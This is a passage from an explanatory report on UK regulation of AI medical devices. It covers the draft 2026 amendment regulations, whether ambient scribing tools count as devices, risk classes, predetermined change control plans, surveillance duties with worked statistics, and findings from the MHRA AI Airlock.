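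It means that a manufacturer keeps showing that its product works after the first sale. Writing for a business audience, Bicknell said companies will have to demonstrate that products are safe and effective at launch and "remain so in practice". The Health Innovation Network, which helps the NHS adopt new technology, commented on the June findings in *Aligning vision and reality*. It proposed tracking how staff use a tool, what happens to the patients, and whether the anticipated failures are occurring. It also wanted standard national guidance so that hospitals would monitor the same tool in the same way.

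A hospital that tracks outcomes in this way could notice a loss of accuracy that produces no incident reports. But it needs people to collect and analyse the data, and a data-sharing agreement with the manufacturer, none of which the manufacturer can arrange alone.

Mills & Reeve contrasted lifecycle regulation with "one-off approval", and Bicknell wrote of moving beyond such approvals. Nothing in the announced first steps removes the check before sale, so this wording could mislead readers into expecting that check to shrink. The draft rules on what manufacturers must do before sale suggest that ministers intend to keep and revise it. For most manufacturers of medium-risk and high-risk devices, lifecycle regulation will therefore add to the work before launch. Any relief will probably come later, when a manufacturer can update a product without a new assessment.

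Suppliers welcomed the idea when the Commission reported in September. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Ciaron Hoye, health strategy director at the software company OneAdvanced, called the emphasis on continuous monitoring and human oversight "particularly important". Another supplier said in the same article that clinicians still sign off every note before it reaches the record, and that the Commission was right to call for this standard. That supplier has an interest in endorsing a standard its product already meets. Sign-off by a clinician is one form of human oversight, but it does not show whether the software has become less accurate over a year, which is the problem lifecycle regulation is meant to solve.

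### Reactions to the October response, and the doubts about capacity

Most of the detailed commentary from lawyers and trade bodies concerns the June findings or the September recommendations. Reactions to the response itself were shorter and mostly positive. Matt Westmore, chief executive of the Health Research Authority, welcomed it and said the authority would help keep regulatory and research governance "clear, proportionate and connected" as the technology moves into wider use. "Connected" fits the authority's earlier request for a clearer boundary between research and ordinary deployment. For pharmaceutical readers, pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026) highlighted continuous monitoring after deployment.

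A week later, pharmaphorum's *MHRA lays out its thinking on AI and medicines regulation* (2026) reported that the pharmaceutical industry had responded well to the MHRA's 2030 Strategy. That reaction is not evidence that drug companies support the 44 recommendations, because it was to a different document.

Joe McDonald, a former NHS consultant psychiatrist, expressed the clearest caution after the response, on 29 October. *Is regulating AI in the NHS the right decision?* (McDonald, 2026) supported regulating AI, on condition that the regulators move as fast as the products they oversee. McDonald sits on the health and care advisory board of The Access Group, a software supplier, so this is partly an industry view. But the objection matters to patients as well as suppliers, because slow regulators cost suppliers money and can also leave patients exposed to products that have changed since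 anyone last examined them.

techUK had recorded a similar worry in February, when one of its members cautioned about the MHRA's capacity. The concern is hard to dismiss, because all three of the lawyers' adjectives make work for the regulator. Someone at the MHRA or an approved body has to read the monitoring data, assess the plans for future changes and meet companies early. If the number of specialists stays the same, a manufacturer could wait as long for agreement to a change plan as it now waits for a new assessment.

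Paulsen's remarks for the AdvaMed conference amount to the MHRA's reply. Paulsen agreed that regulation "must keep pace" and said that the UK was "moving from policy into practice", citing the Airlock as an example. The 2030 Strategy also includes a new MHRA Centre for AI and Digital Health. The Airlock shows that the MHRA can work closely with a small group of companies, but it is weaker evidence that the agency could do the same for every AI device on the market. The new centre will address McDonald's point only if the MHRA can recruit and pay its staff.

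The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient-safety problems in England, commented on the September recommendations in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). It supported lifecycle regulation and wanted people to have easy ways to raise concerns. In practice, lifecycle regulation depends on people being able to raise concerns, because a nurse who suspects that a tool is giving odd results may be the first to have evidence of a problem. The Commission partly addressed this by recommending better communication about safety concerns for patients and professionals. Publicising the existing Yellow Card scheme might achieve more than creating a new reporting system.

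The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam (2026), made a related argument on the day the Commission reported. It wrote that regulation can set requirements for transparency or responsibility, but the habits that develop on wards and in diagnostic departments will influence how AI becomes part of care. This is the "system-wide" part of the Commission's conclusion, which the lawyers left out of their November phrase. Mills & Reeve had noticed the same difficulty in June, when it called the reforms a challenging task for the NHS as well as for regulators.

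### How far commercial interest affects the lawyers' reading

Law firms publish articles like these partly to attract business from the companies that the reforms will affect. Bicknell's article ends with an invitation to contact the team and advertises a networking event on digital health. Firms have a reason to describe the changes as large and preparation as urgent, because clients who expect little to happen before 2028 have less reason to seek advice now.

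This interest does not mean that the firms misread the documents. Their account of the general direction matches the MHRA's own, and a firm that regularly misled clients about the law would lose them. The interest is more likely to affect what a firm emphasises. Mills & Reeve, for example, quoted a professional who found the system too restrictive but none who found it too loose. However, the firm also works for NHS bodies, which gives it some reason to consider the hospital's side of a contract, and its June list included the division of responsibility.

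Mills & Reeve states that its content is correct on the date of publication and asks readers not to rely on it as legal advice. Gowling WLG warns readers against acting, or deciding not to act, based on its website alone. These standard disclaimers make it hard for a client who redesigns a product based on a free article to hold the firm responsible if the rules turn out differently.

A company that wants to rely on the "shift" should therefore pay for advice on its own product, and ask the lawyer which recommendation is behind each claim and whether that recommendation is in force, in draft or only accepted. On the June evidence, it should be most sceptical when a law firm predicts lighter regulation, because the respondents who wanted that were mainly the firms' own clients.

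## Bringing an AI medical device to market

A company with a new AI product has to decide whether the product is a medical device, which risk class it falls into, what evidence to gather, which route to market to take, and when to involve the regulator. Ministers have drafted amendments to the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 that would change several of these decisions, and the accepted recommendations could later change some of them again.

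### The draft regulations of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, the MHRA published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 on a World Trade Organization portal that lets other countries comment (MHRA, 2026). The draft covers what manufacturers must do before selling a device. It applies to general devices, active implants and tests on bodily samples, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. A survey on the likely costs and benefits closed on 19 June.

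Law firms agree on the main changes. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026) lists stronger evidence requirements, new classification rules and a route for devices already approved abroad. *MHRA Publishes Draft Statutory Instrument* (Hill, 2026) adds stricter requirements for software to this list. The resulting rules would closely resemble current EU device law, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform*.

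The draft Regulations have two parts. In *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, Trotter and Read (2026) expect Part A, on access to the British market, to take effect about six months after the Regulations are made. Even if ministers made them in January 2027, Part A would not start until about July. The draft appeared four months before the Commission reported, so clients have reason to question any adviser who presents it as the Commission's work.

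### Is the product a medical device?

Ambient voice technology, which turns a consultation into notes, illustrates the intended purpose test well because adding one feature can change whether a product counts as a medical device. On 29 July 2026, the MHRA published guidance with nine examples, and NHS England wrote to the heads of NHS trusts about it the same day. The table summarises the examples in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026).

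| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation for a clinician to check | No |
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to check | No |
| Sorts what was said into lists, such as current medicines, and prompts for missing entries | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary from the consultation and the existing record | No |
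| Summarises, with optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| Saves notes without review, decides which follow-up tests are needed and orders them | Yes |
| Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

The first five products rearrange information that someone has already spoken or recorded. Offering the code for asthma when a doctor says "asthma" is clerical work, but software that infers asthma when the doctor mentions only a wheeze and an inhaler is probably a device. Clinician review does not keep a product outside the Regulations, since a clinician also reviews the suggested diagnoses in the last example.

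A disclaimer does not stop a product from being a medical device. The supplier of the "insights" product warns users that the feature does not replace traditional diagnosis, but the MHRA still treats the product as a device because the supplier built and advertised a diagnostic function. The advertised summariser works exactly like the ordinary one, but its advertising makes it a device. A supplier therefore needs to check its website and sales slides as carefully as its code.

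The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), the professional body for hospital doctors, objected that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them. It also worried that responsibility would fall on individual clinicians and trusts. A summary that leaves out a patient's chest pain can mislead the next doctor however the product is marketed. The MHRA argues that clinical usefulness alone cannot make software a device, because a program that summarises a meeting between specialists would then be one too. The MHRA has the better reading of the current definition, but the RCP has identified a safety problem that the definition leaves hospitals to manage.

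General-purpose language models make the test harder to apply. Unlike a conventional dictation program, a large language model can suggest a diagnosis without being specifically programmed to, so the supplier has to restrict it. It may also add a diagnosis to a note when nobody mentioned one. The MHRA says that unintended outputs and misuse do not in themselves create a new intended purpose. It says manufacturers should still design products to behave consistently with the stated purpose, consider what a reasonable user would expect the product to do, and use warnings only after trying to remove the risk through design.

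The MHRA has set no error rate at which a known behaviour becomes an intended one. If a supplier's own records showed that one note in fifty contained a diagnosis nobody had mentioned, and that doctors found these additions useful, the supplier could call them errors and leave them in. A careful supplier would test for such additions before launch, block them where it can, and repeat the test whenever the provider of the underlying model updates it. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider device status whenever they change a product.

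The EU definition of a medical device includes "prediction" and "prognosis", but the British definition does not. The MHRA reproduces the British definition in its guidance, yet in its examples it tests products for both purposes as well as for diagnosis and treatment. The maker of a tool that only predicts, for example, which patients will return to hospital should take advice before relying on the narrower British wording, especially as the draft regulations follow EU law closely.

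A product that falls outside medical device law may not be easier to sell. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* reports that suppliers generally need medical device registration to join the NHS registry of ambient voice products. If the MHRA does not consider a plain transcription tool a device, its supplier should ask NHS England how to meet that condition.

If ministers adopt the Commission's proposal to update the definition of a device, products that now fall just outside the definition may come within it, so their suppliers should budget for that possibility.

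### Which risk class?

Great Britain still classifies software under rules from a 1993 EU directive, two of which matter most for ambient voice products. Rule 10 puts a device that allows "direct diagnosis" in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital functions whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Under Rule 12, an active device is in class I if no other rule covers it.

The MHRA interprets "direct diagnosis" broadly. The term covers software that makes a diagnosis by itself, software that provides decisive information for one, and software whose maker claims it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic work. A voice product that estimates the probability of a disease, for doctors to rely on when choosing treatment, is therefore class IIa. A supplier that adds such a feature to an unregulated summariser could go from having no device obligations to needing a certificate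 from an approved body, without a period in class I to prepare.

Software that treats patients can face less scrutiny than software that diagnoses them. The corresponding rule for treatment covers devices that deliver energy to the body, so a therapy chatbot normally falls into class I. Patient Safety Learning (2026), summarising an article in the trade journal HSJ, reported that the draft regulations would keep this difference. Under the draft, a company could self-certify a chatbot for people with severe mental illness, which would be in the same class as a walking stick. Regulatory leaders had raised concerns about this part of the draft.

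This criticism is strong, because a chatbot that gives a suicidal patient bad advice can do as much harm as one that misses the diagnosis. The Commission is concerned about self-declared class I products, so the maker of a therapy chatbot should not treat the draft as a promise that it can keep self-certifying. HTN's account of the report also mentions a proportionate approach to low-risk devices, so the change need not require an approved body to assess every wellness app.

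For other software, the draft may lead to rules like the EU's. The EU puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default, and in IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Some decision-support tools that are class I in Britain are therefore class IIa or higher in the EU. Hill Dickinson expects reclassification to create more compliance work for some manufacturers.

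AI that analyses blood or tissue samples may come under the separate rules for in vitro diagnostics. The MHRA's *An update on our plans for med tech regulatory change* (2024) proposed dividing these diagnostics into four classes, A to D, and letting manufacturers assess most class B products themselves if they held a certificate for their quality management system.

A manufacturer's device could be reclassified twice, first under the draft regulations and again after the 2027 consultation. To avoid paying for two assessments, the manufacturer could prepare its evidence now to the standard of the highest class it can reasonably expect.

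### What evidence does the device need?

Every device, even in class I, needs technical documentation and a clinical evaluation. The evaluation may use published studies, data on an equivalent device or the manufacturer's own trials. For an AI tool that reads chest X-rays, a sensible technical file would show the tool's accuracy on scans the developers did not use in training, with separate results for different hospitals and makes of scanner. It would also show how radiologists perform with the tool, because they can perform worse with an accurate model if they trust it too readily.

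The draft regulations would raise the evidence requirements. HTN reports that 61% of respondents to the call for evidence considered the current clinical evidence requirements insufficient. The Commission also wanted regulators to treat health equity as a critical aspect of safety and performance. If the MHRA makes this a requirement, manufacturers will have to show how their devices perform for groups such as older patients or ethnic minorities, not just on average.

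Manufacturers can record patients' age, sex and ethnicity in trials before any law changes, provided the trial has ethical approval for it. This takes little effort during the trial, but recovering the information two years later may be impossible. Small groups need particular attention because a study with 2,000 patients may contain only 40 from one ethnic group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in accuracy.

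### UKCA, CE marking and approvals from abroad

A manufacturer can sell a device in Great Britain under the UKCA mark, which shows that the device meets the British Regulations. It can also use a CE mark obtained under EU law. Britain accepts CE marks until 30 June 2028 for most devices certified under the old EU directives, or until the certificate expires if that is earlier, and until 30 June 2030 for devices that meet the current EU Medical Device Regulation.

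In February 2026, the MHRA consulted on recognising CE-marked devices indefinitely. The existing legal deadlines apply until ministers amend the Regulations, so a manufacturer should keep them in its plan. If ministers adopt indefinite recognition, many companies that sell in the EU will have little reason to pay for a UKCA certificate as well.

The draft's International Reliance Pathway, the route for devices approved abroad, may not be open to most American AI devices. In a 2024 policy statement, the MHRA proposed to exclude software that entered a foreign market on the basis of its equivalence to an earlier product, which is how most AI devices reach the US market. American AI companies should check whether the final regulations keep this exclusion before counting on the pathway.

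A UKCA mark alone is not enough in Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies under the Windsor Framework, the agreement that governs its trade with Great Britain and the EU. A manufacturer based in Great Britain also needs an authorised representative in Northern Ireland or the EU. A CE mark may therefore be simpler for a company that wants to supply the NHS in all four nations. The company should still check its product's EU risk class first, because a product it can self-certify in Great Britain may need an outside assessor for Northern Ireland.

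### Staged authorisation

Staged authorisation would give promising AI models another route to market. The Commission's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compared the idea to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain, and the trade press repeated the comparison.

The Commission asked for AI-ready providers, additional risk controls and further evidence before full authorisation. To see what this leaves open, suppose a company has a model that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays and has performed well in tests on stored scans.

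- **Entry:** the MHRA might require those test results, a risk assessment and an agreement with three hospitals. It has not said what the minimum evidence would be, which kinds of product could apply, or whether the MHRA or an approved body would decide.
- **Limits:** the permission might cover adults at those three hospitals only. The government has set no cap on sites, patients or time.
- **Supervision:** a radiologist might read every scan before seeing the model's answer. Someone would have to pay for that time, and the government has not said who.
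- **Evidence to lift the limits:** the company might have to show that the model finds at least as many cancers as radiologists do. The government has published no thresholds, and no rule on what happens to a product that falls just short.

Collecting the evidence could take longer than "earlier access" suggests. If 1% of patients have lung cancer, 10,000 X-rays will include about 100 cases. A model that found 90 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. The hospitals would also have to follow up patients whose X-rays looked clear, perhaps for a year or more, to find the cancers everyone had missed.

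Supporters expect patients to benefit sooner, and the Commission spoke of "world-first access" for people in the UK. Real use also produces evidence that laboratory testing cannot, such as whether staff ignore the tool when they are busy. Clare Fripp of the medical equipment maker Philips said in the Commission's press release that real-world evidence can reveal risks after deployment, improve products and demonstrate their value. Philips would gain from an earlier route to market, but the argument does not depend on its interest, because trials on carefully selected patients often overstate how well a tool will work elsewhere.

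The main objection is that hospitals would use the tool on some patients before anyone knew how safe it was. Supervision reduces the risk only if the supervisors stay alert, and people tend to check a machine less carefully after it has been right many times. The route could also disappoint manufacturers. A hospital whose radiologists still read every scan saves no staff time, so it may not want to pay the full price. Investors would have to fund the company through a first stage of unknown length, and foreign regulators might give little weight to a provisional British permission.

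Products could also get stuck at an early stage, and hospitals could come to depend on tools that nobody has fully assessed. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has approved some drugs on early evidence, on condition that companies confirm the benefit later, and some companies took many years to finish the confirmatory trials. In 2022, Congress let the agency require a trial to be under way before approval. A British scheme could avoid similar delays by setting an expiry date for each stage and naming an official who must decide whether to extend, widen or withdraw the permission.

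In the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the government commits only to exploring such pathways. A company that needs patient data now should plan a clinical investigation, which the law already allows. The company must normally notify the MHRA at least 60 days before starting an investigation of an unmarked device, and obtain ethical approval.

### The EU AI Act, and whether Britain's approach is better for industry

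A manufacturer that sells in the EU must also comply with the EU AI Act, a general AI law that applies alongside device law. An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if EU device law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to examine it. The manufacturer must then manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and automatic logs, explain the system to its users, and design it for human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The notified body checks these requirements as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a second certificate.

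These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the amendments EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 move the date to 2 August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) welcomed the extra time but noted that manufacturers would still have to comply with two sets of rules. The firm expects AI requirements to appear in EU device law or its guidance as well, so companies should watch both.

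Gowling WLG prefers Britain's approach, which leaves AI to each sector's regulator, because a regulator such as the MHRA can adapt faster than the EU can amend a detailed code. The firm is probably right for companies that sell only in Great Britain. They deal with one body of device law, and the MHRA can clarify a point in guidance within months, as it did for ambient voice products. The EU has meanwhile had to amend its AI Act before the main duties for devices began to apply, which supports the firm's point that detailed rules are hard to write for a fast-moving technology.

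A lighter British regime helps a company less if it also exports to the EU, because it must still meet the EU's rules. Any British requirement that differs from the EU's, such as a new risk class or a special report, adds work, although the company can use the same trial data and much of the same documentation in both markets. The larger burden may come after launch. If Britain allowed a quick update that the EU had not yet assessed, the company would have to run two versions of its model or make British patients wait for the EU's decision.

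Ministers seem to have accepted part of this argument, since the draft regulations bring British device law closer to the EU's and the MHRA has consulted on accepting CE marks indefinitely. But the EU is also revising its device law, so if Britain copies the current version, the two systems could diverge again soon afterwards.

The choice between the two approaches therefore matters most to small companies with only NHS customers. A company that plans to export should usually design its evidence for the EU first and treat British flexibility as a bonus. It should also take advice on whether and how the AI Act applies in Northern Ireland, which is a separate question from device law.

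### When to ask the regulator

The best time to approach the MHRA is before spending money on a clinical study, because a change of purpose or risk class can make the study useless. The MHRA's customer service centre already answers enquiries about borderline products, and asks for the product's details, its intended purpose and an explanation of how it works. A precise question such as "Does our summary become a device if it lists possible diagnoses that the patient raised?" gets a more useful reply than "Is our scribe regulated?"

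A company should keep the reply on file but not treat it as a ruling. The MHRA describes its guidance as an incomplete statement of the law and accepts no liability for losses from relying on it. An approved body can explain its procedures, but it cannot act as a consultant on a device it will later assess. Independent regulatory advice is therefore worth paying for when a product is difficult. Some companies can also test a problem with the MHRA in the AI Airlock.

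Trade bodies, like the Commission, wanted more predictable contact with regulators. When the Commission reported, Emma Lawrence of the BioIndustry Association asked for "clear, safe and predictable routes to market", and Steve Lee of ABHI, which represents health technology companies, praised its focus on a predictable approach. A published deadline for replies would give them much of what they want, because at present a start-up may not know whether a regulator will answer its question before its money runs out, even if it asks early.

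## Updating and monitoring an AI device after launch

Lifecycle regulation requires a manufacturer to control changes to a device and monitor its performance for as long as it is in use. The law on monitoring is already in force in Great Britain, but the law on planned changes is still a draft.

### Changing a device under current law

A manufacturer that wants to change a certified device must decide whether the change is significant. If it is, the manufacturer must go back to its approved body, which may reassess the device. Minor changes do not require recertification, so Hill Dickinson is too sweeping when it describes software changes in general as requiring it. But companies do struggle to tell which changes are minor.

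The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains why. The main British guidance on significant changes is an old European document, many manufacturers consult newer EU guidance instead, and approved bodies are still working out how to treat AI. The report describes PANProfiler Colorectal, Panakeia's software for analysing slides of bowel tissue. Panakeia improved the software's accuracy by refining its data and model, without changing the intended purpose, clinical claim or risk class. The company concluded that current rules could in principle accommodate the update, but that clearer guidance would remove a lot of doubt. Without it, a company may submit every improvement for full review out of caution, or carelessly release a change that someone should have checked.

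### A predetermined change control plan, step by step

Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer and the approved body agree during the original assessment which changes the manufacturer may make later and how it must test them. In 2023 the MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published five principles for such plans: plans should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life.

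Suppose a company sells software that looks for broken wrists on adults' X-rays, and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new X-ray machines. The company, its product and all the figures are invented. Its plan might work like this:

1. The company lists the permitted changes. It may retrain the same model on new images of adult wrists and adjust the processing of images from new machines. It may not add other bones or other patients.
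2. It sets aside test data: 3,000 X-rays, 600 of them showing fractures, from hospitals that supplied no training images. Specialists have confirmed every diagnosis. The company replaces some of the images each year, because developers who test against the same set again and again end up tuning the model to it.
3. It fixes acceptance thresholds. A new version must find at least 92% of the fractures, raise no more false alarms than the old one, and meet minimum standards for older patients and for each make of machine. If a version fails any of these tests, the company does not release it.
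4. It prepares for rollback. Two hospitals use the new version for a month while the old one stays ready on the company's servers. A named manager must order a return to the old version if accuracy falls below a stated level.
5. It notifies users before the switch, giving the version number, the date, what has changed and the new test results. Radiologists who have learned where the old version goes wrong need to know that its weak points may have moved.

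The thresholds are the hardest part to get right. The MHRA found in Phase 2 that a statistically detectable change is different from a clinically important one. A company with 100,000 test images could detect a fall of half a percentage point that would affect hardly anyone's treatment, while a company testing on 40 patients with a rare disease could easily miss a fall of ten points. The plan should therefore explain why 92% is good enough for patients, as well as how the company will measure it.

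NHS England produced a detailed plan for Safe Summarisation, a tool that uses a language model to draft hospital discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to the prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring settings. Each type of change has its own triggers, evidence requirements and human sign-off. NHS England monitors how often the tool invents content, whether the source material supports its statements, and whether it leaves things out. The same measures determine whether an update can go ahead, so a company that wants quick updates has a reason to monitor well.

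### Changes that need a fresh assessment

A company cannot use a plan to give its device a new purpose. Under NHS guidance for developers, new functions that change the intended purpose need extra review and perhaps a complete reassessment. For example, the wrist company could not extend its software to children under the plan above, because children's bones have growth plates that can look like fractures.

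The size of a technical change does not reliably indicate its importance. DeepX Health, which makes a tool for sorting skin lesions by urgency, explored a plan for clinicians to gradually stop confirming the tool's results. That might require no change to the model, but it would remove the person who catches the model's mistakes and could put the device in a different risk class. NHS England found that even replacing a product's underlying language model could be a minor change if the new model belongs to the same family and reasons in the same way.

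Small updates can also add up to a significant change. Numan, a weight-loss company, took an AI assistant to an MHRA workshop. Participants were comfortable with general advice on diet, but once the product combined blood results, a memory of the user's history and personalised explanations, many thought it looked like a medical device, although each feature was low-risk by itself. A manufacturer should therefore review the whole product periodically, even if it has approved every update correctly.

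It is not yet settled whether a plan can cover some kinds of extension. The developers of Eye2Gene, which helps to identify the gene behind an inherited eye disease, asked whether a plan could cover adding genes as scientists learn more about them. Octopath, whose software examines tissue slides, asked a similar question about new types of cancer. The MHRA thinks such extensions may be feasible but that the method needs more work. It would therefore be premature for a company to promise investors that a plan for one cancer will cover another.

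### How the draft rules treat these plans

The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would write predetermined change control plans into British law for the first time. A plan would be optional, but Latham & Watkins reports that an approved body would have to approve it and the manufacturer would have to keep it in the technical documentation. Trotter and Read add that the manufacturer must support its changes with a robust quality system, risk management and post-market data. Latham & Watkins expected ministers to adopt the rules in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027.

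The provisions cover only devices that an approved body oversees, which for general devices means class IIa and above. Makers of class I devices and of general diagnostic tests on samples could not use them. That is less of a loss because these makers assess their own updates without waiting for an approved body. But if the 2027 consultation leads ministers to move a product from class I to class IIa, its maker will need outside approval for significant changes. A company that might be affected could start keeping an internal plan now and submit it later.

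In the Phase 2 report, the MHRA recommended that its guidance on plans cover the scope of changes, links to monitoring, triggers, acceptance criteria, version control and rollback. The list omits notice to users, and hospitals that comment on the December draft should ask for it because they need to know which version their staff are using.

### The surveillance duties in force since June 2025

The current duties come from the Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply to every class of device, including self-declared class I products.

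An incident includes any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, an error in use that its design encourages, and inadequate instructions. It is serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The words "indirectly" and "might" are important for AI. Software that misses a fracture can harm a patient indirectly, because the patient may go home without treatment. If a radiologist catches the mistake in time, it can still be a serious incident because of the harm it might have caused.

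| Serious incident | Latest date for the manufacturer's report to the MHRA |
|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days after the manufacturer becomes aware of it |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The manufacturer should not wait until these deadlines to report. It must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. For a class I device, it must write a surveillance report at least every three years. It must update a fuller safety report every two years for a class IIa device and every year for a class IIb or III device.

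If a manufacturer corrects a safety problem in devices already in use, it must inform the MHRA and send users a field safety notice. This can apply to software patches. If the wrist company went back to its old version because the new one missed fractures, an ordinary release note would probably not be enough.

The Yellow Card scheme also takes reports of device problems, although health staff in Scotland and Northern Ireland use their own national reporting centres. A useful report on an AI device identifies the product and version number, and explains what the software produced, what the clinician did and what later proved to be true. Without the version number, investigators may test software that has changed since the incident. The MHRA's Phase 2 recommendations include considering how to strengthen incident reporting for AI devices.

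The surveillance rules work best when something identifiable goes wrong, but the MHRA acknowledges that some AI systems may change continuously in ways that are hard to observe. It also acknowledges that manufacturers are unclear about what to monitor, how often to monitor it, and which changes should concern them.

### A worked example of a fall in accuracy (invented)

Suppose the wrist software obtained its certificate with a sensitivity of 92%, meaning it found 92% of the fractures in its tests. One hospital later checks 50 patients who definitely had fractures and sees that the software found fractures in 43 of them, or 86%.

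To judge whether this could be chance, the company can divide the shortfall by its standard error, which measures how much a percentage typically varies between samples of a given size:

z = (p₀ − p) ÷ √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Here p₀ is the expected sensitivity, p is the observed sensitivity and n is the number of true cases. For one hospital, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 50), or about 0.038, so the shortfall of 0.06 is about 1.6 standard errors. If the software's true sensitivity were still 92%, a hospital with 50 cases would see seven or more misses about one time in ten. If 40 such hospitals each checked their own results, about four would see a result this bad by chance.

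If four hospitals pool their results and find 172 of 200 fractures, the detection rate is again 86%, but the standard error falls to about 0.019 and the shortfall is about 3.1 standard errors. Chance would produce a result this poor only about three times in a thousand, so the company should look for a cause. None of the four hospitals could have reached this conclusion from its own 50 cases.

Pooled results still need to be checked site by site. The same total could come from the software finding 35 of 50 fractures at one hospital and 137 of 150 in total across the other three. It would then be doing well at three hospitals and very badly at the fourth, perhaps because of a new X-ray machine. Pooling also requires that the hospitals use the same version of the software and that the company did not select these four because their results looked poor.

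The 92% has a margin of error too. If it came from a study with only 200 fractures, the gap between the two results would be about 1.9 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence. A company that tests its device on few patients before launch will find it harder to recognise a decline afterwards.

All of this depends on confirmed diagnoses. The first hospital knows about the seven fractures the software missed only because a radiologist spotted them or the patients came back in pain. If four of those patients had gone elsewhere, the hospital would have counted 43 successes out of 46 known fractures. Its measured sensitivity would have been 93%, slightly better than the certified figure, even though the software had found only 86% of the fractures.

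### What the accepted recommendations would add

Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare* lists continuous monitoring in real-world use among the Commission's main recommendations. HTN reports that 65% of respondents to the call for evidence wanted more done on post-market surveillance. The Commission also called for regular performance reporting. Together, these changes would move manufacturers from reporting incidents towards continuously measuring accuracy. The government has accepted the principle but has not yet set the measures or reporting frequency.

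It also has to decide who will supply the data. The manufacturer usually has a log of the software's outputs, while the hospital has the records that show whether they were right. Somebody must combine the two to calculate sensitivity. Hospitals could send outcomes to each manufacturer under separate agreements, but a national system would make pooling the data much easier.

In Phase 2, NHS England investigated using its Federated Data Platform, which connects data from NHS organisations in England, to monitor Safe Summarisation. Unusually, NHS England both makes the tool and runs the platform. A private company would need permission to use the platform, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would need their own arrangements. For tissue slides, another possible source of monitoring data is external quality assessment, in which an outside organisation checks the work of many laboratories.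 This can reveal problems with image quality before patient outcomes are known.

The Commission also wanted the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers. The MHRA can already demand information, order a manufacturer to comply with the Regulations, stop sales and prosecute. These powers are better suited to a plainly unsafe device than to one that has become slightly less accurate at some hospitals. For AI, the most useful additions would probably be powers to require performance data for each version and site, and to restrict a device to the uses in which it still works well. Ministers have accepted the recommendation but have not yet defined the powers, so manufacturers have no new penalties to plan for.

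Part of the legal basis could come from the Health Bill. Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026) reported that the government's amendments to the bill would support information sharing and the future development of a licensing regime for medical devices. If the MHRA issued licences itself, it could attach monitoring conditions and suspend the licence of a manufacturer that ignored them. But ministers tabled the amendments before the Commission published its report, and they would still have to design the regime.

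### What the AI Airlock has tested

The MHRA started the AI Airlock in spring 2024 with a pilot of four technologies. Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reports that the pilot showed a need for monitoring after launch, to detect whether a product's performance changes or users rely on it too much.

Phase 2 began in April 2025 with £1 million of funding. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications.

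| Product | What it does | Main lesson for updating or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from consultations | Results in artificial tests can differ from results on real notes |
| Nu & Aegis | Supports and monitors people who are losing weight | Low-risk features can together make a product look like a medical device |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts discharge summaries | The measures used for monitoring can also decide whether an update goes ahead |
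| Eye2Gene | Helps identify genetic eye diseases | Statistical alarms are hard to set when patients are few and diagnoses uncertain |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | Good average accuracy can hide poor results for some skin tones |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses slides of bowel tissue | Companies need clearer guidance on improvements that leave the purpose unchanged |
| Octopath | Examines slides for signs of cancer | Sensitivity of about 91% overall can still vary noticeably from week to week |

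Some of the lessons are better supported than others. Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went through technical testing. Experts discussed the other four in workshops, so those results show what the experts consider plausible.

Even the technical tests took place outside patient care. The testing that the MHRA calls "real-world" used past or synthetic data, and the companies wrote their own case studies.

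TORTUS found that, without active safeguards, about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content outside the product's stated purpose, such as a diagnosis that nobody had made. With safeguards, the figure was 20%. The company tested two safeguards. One removed invented content and worked both in the laboratory and on real notes. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the software. It did well in artificial tests but made no significant difference to real notes, because real users were not trying to manipulate the software. A product can therefore pass a demanding test without the company learning much about how it performs in ordinary use.

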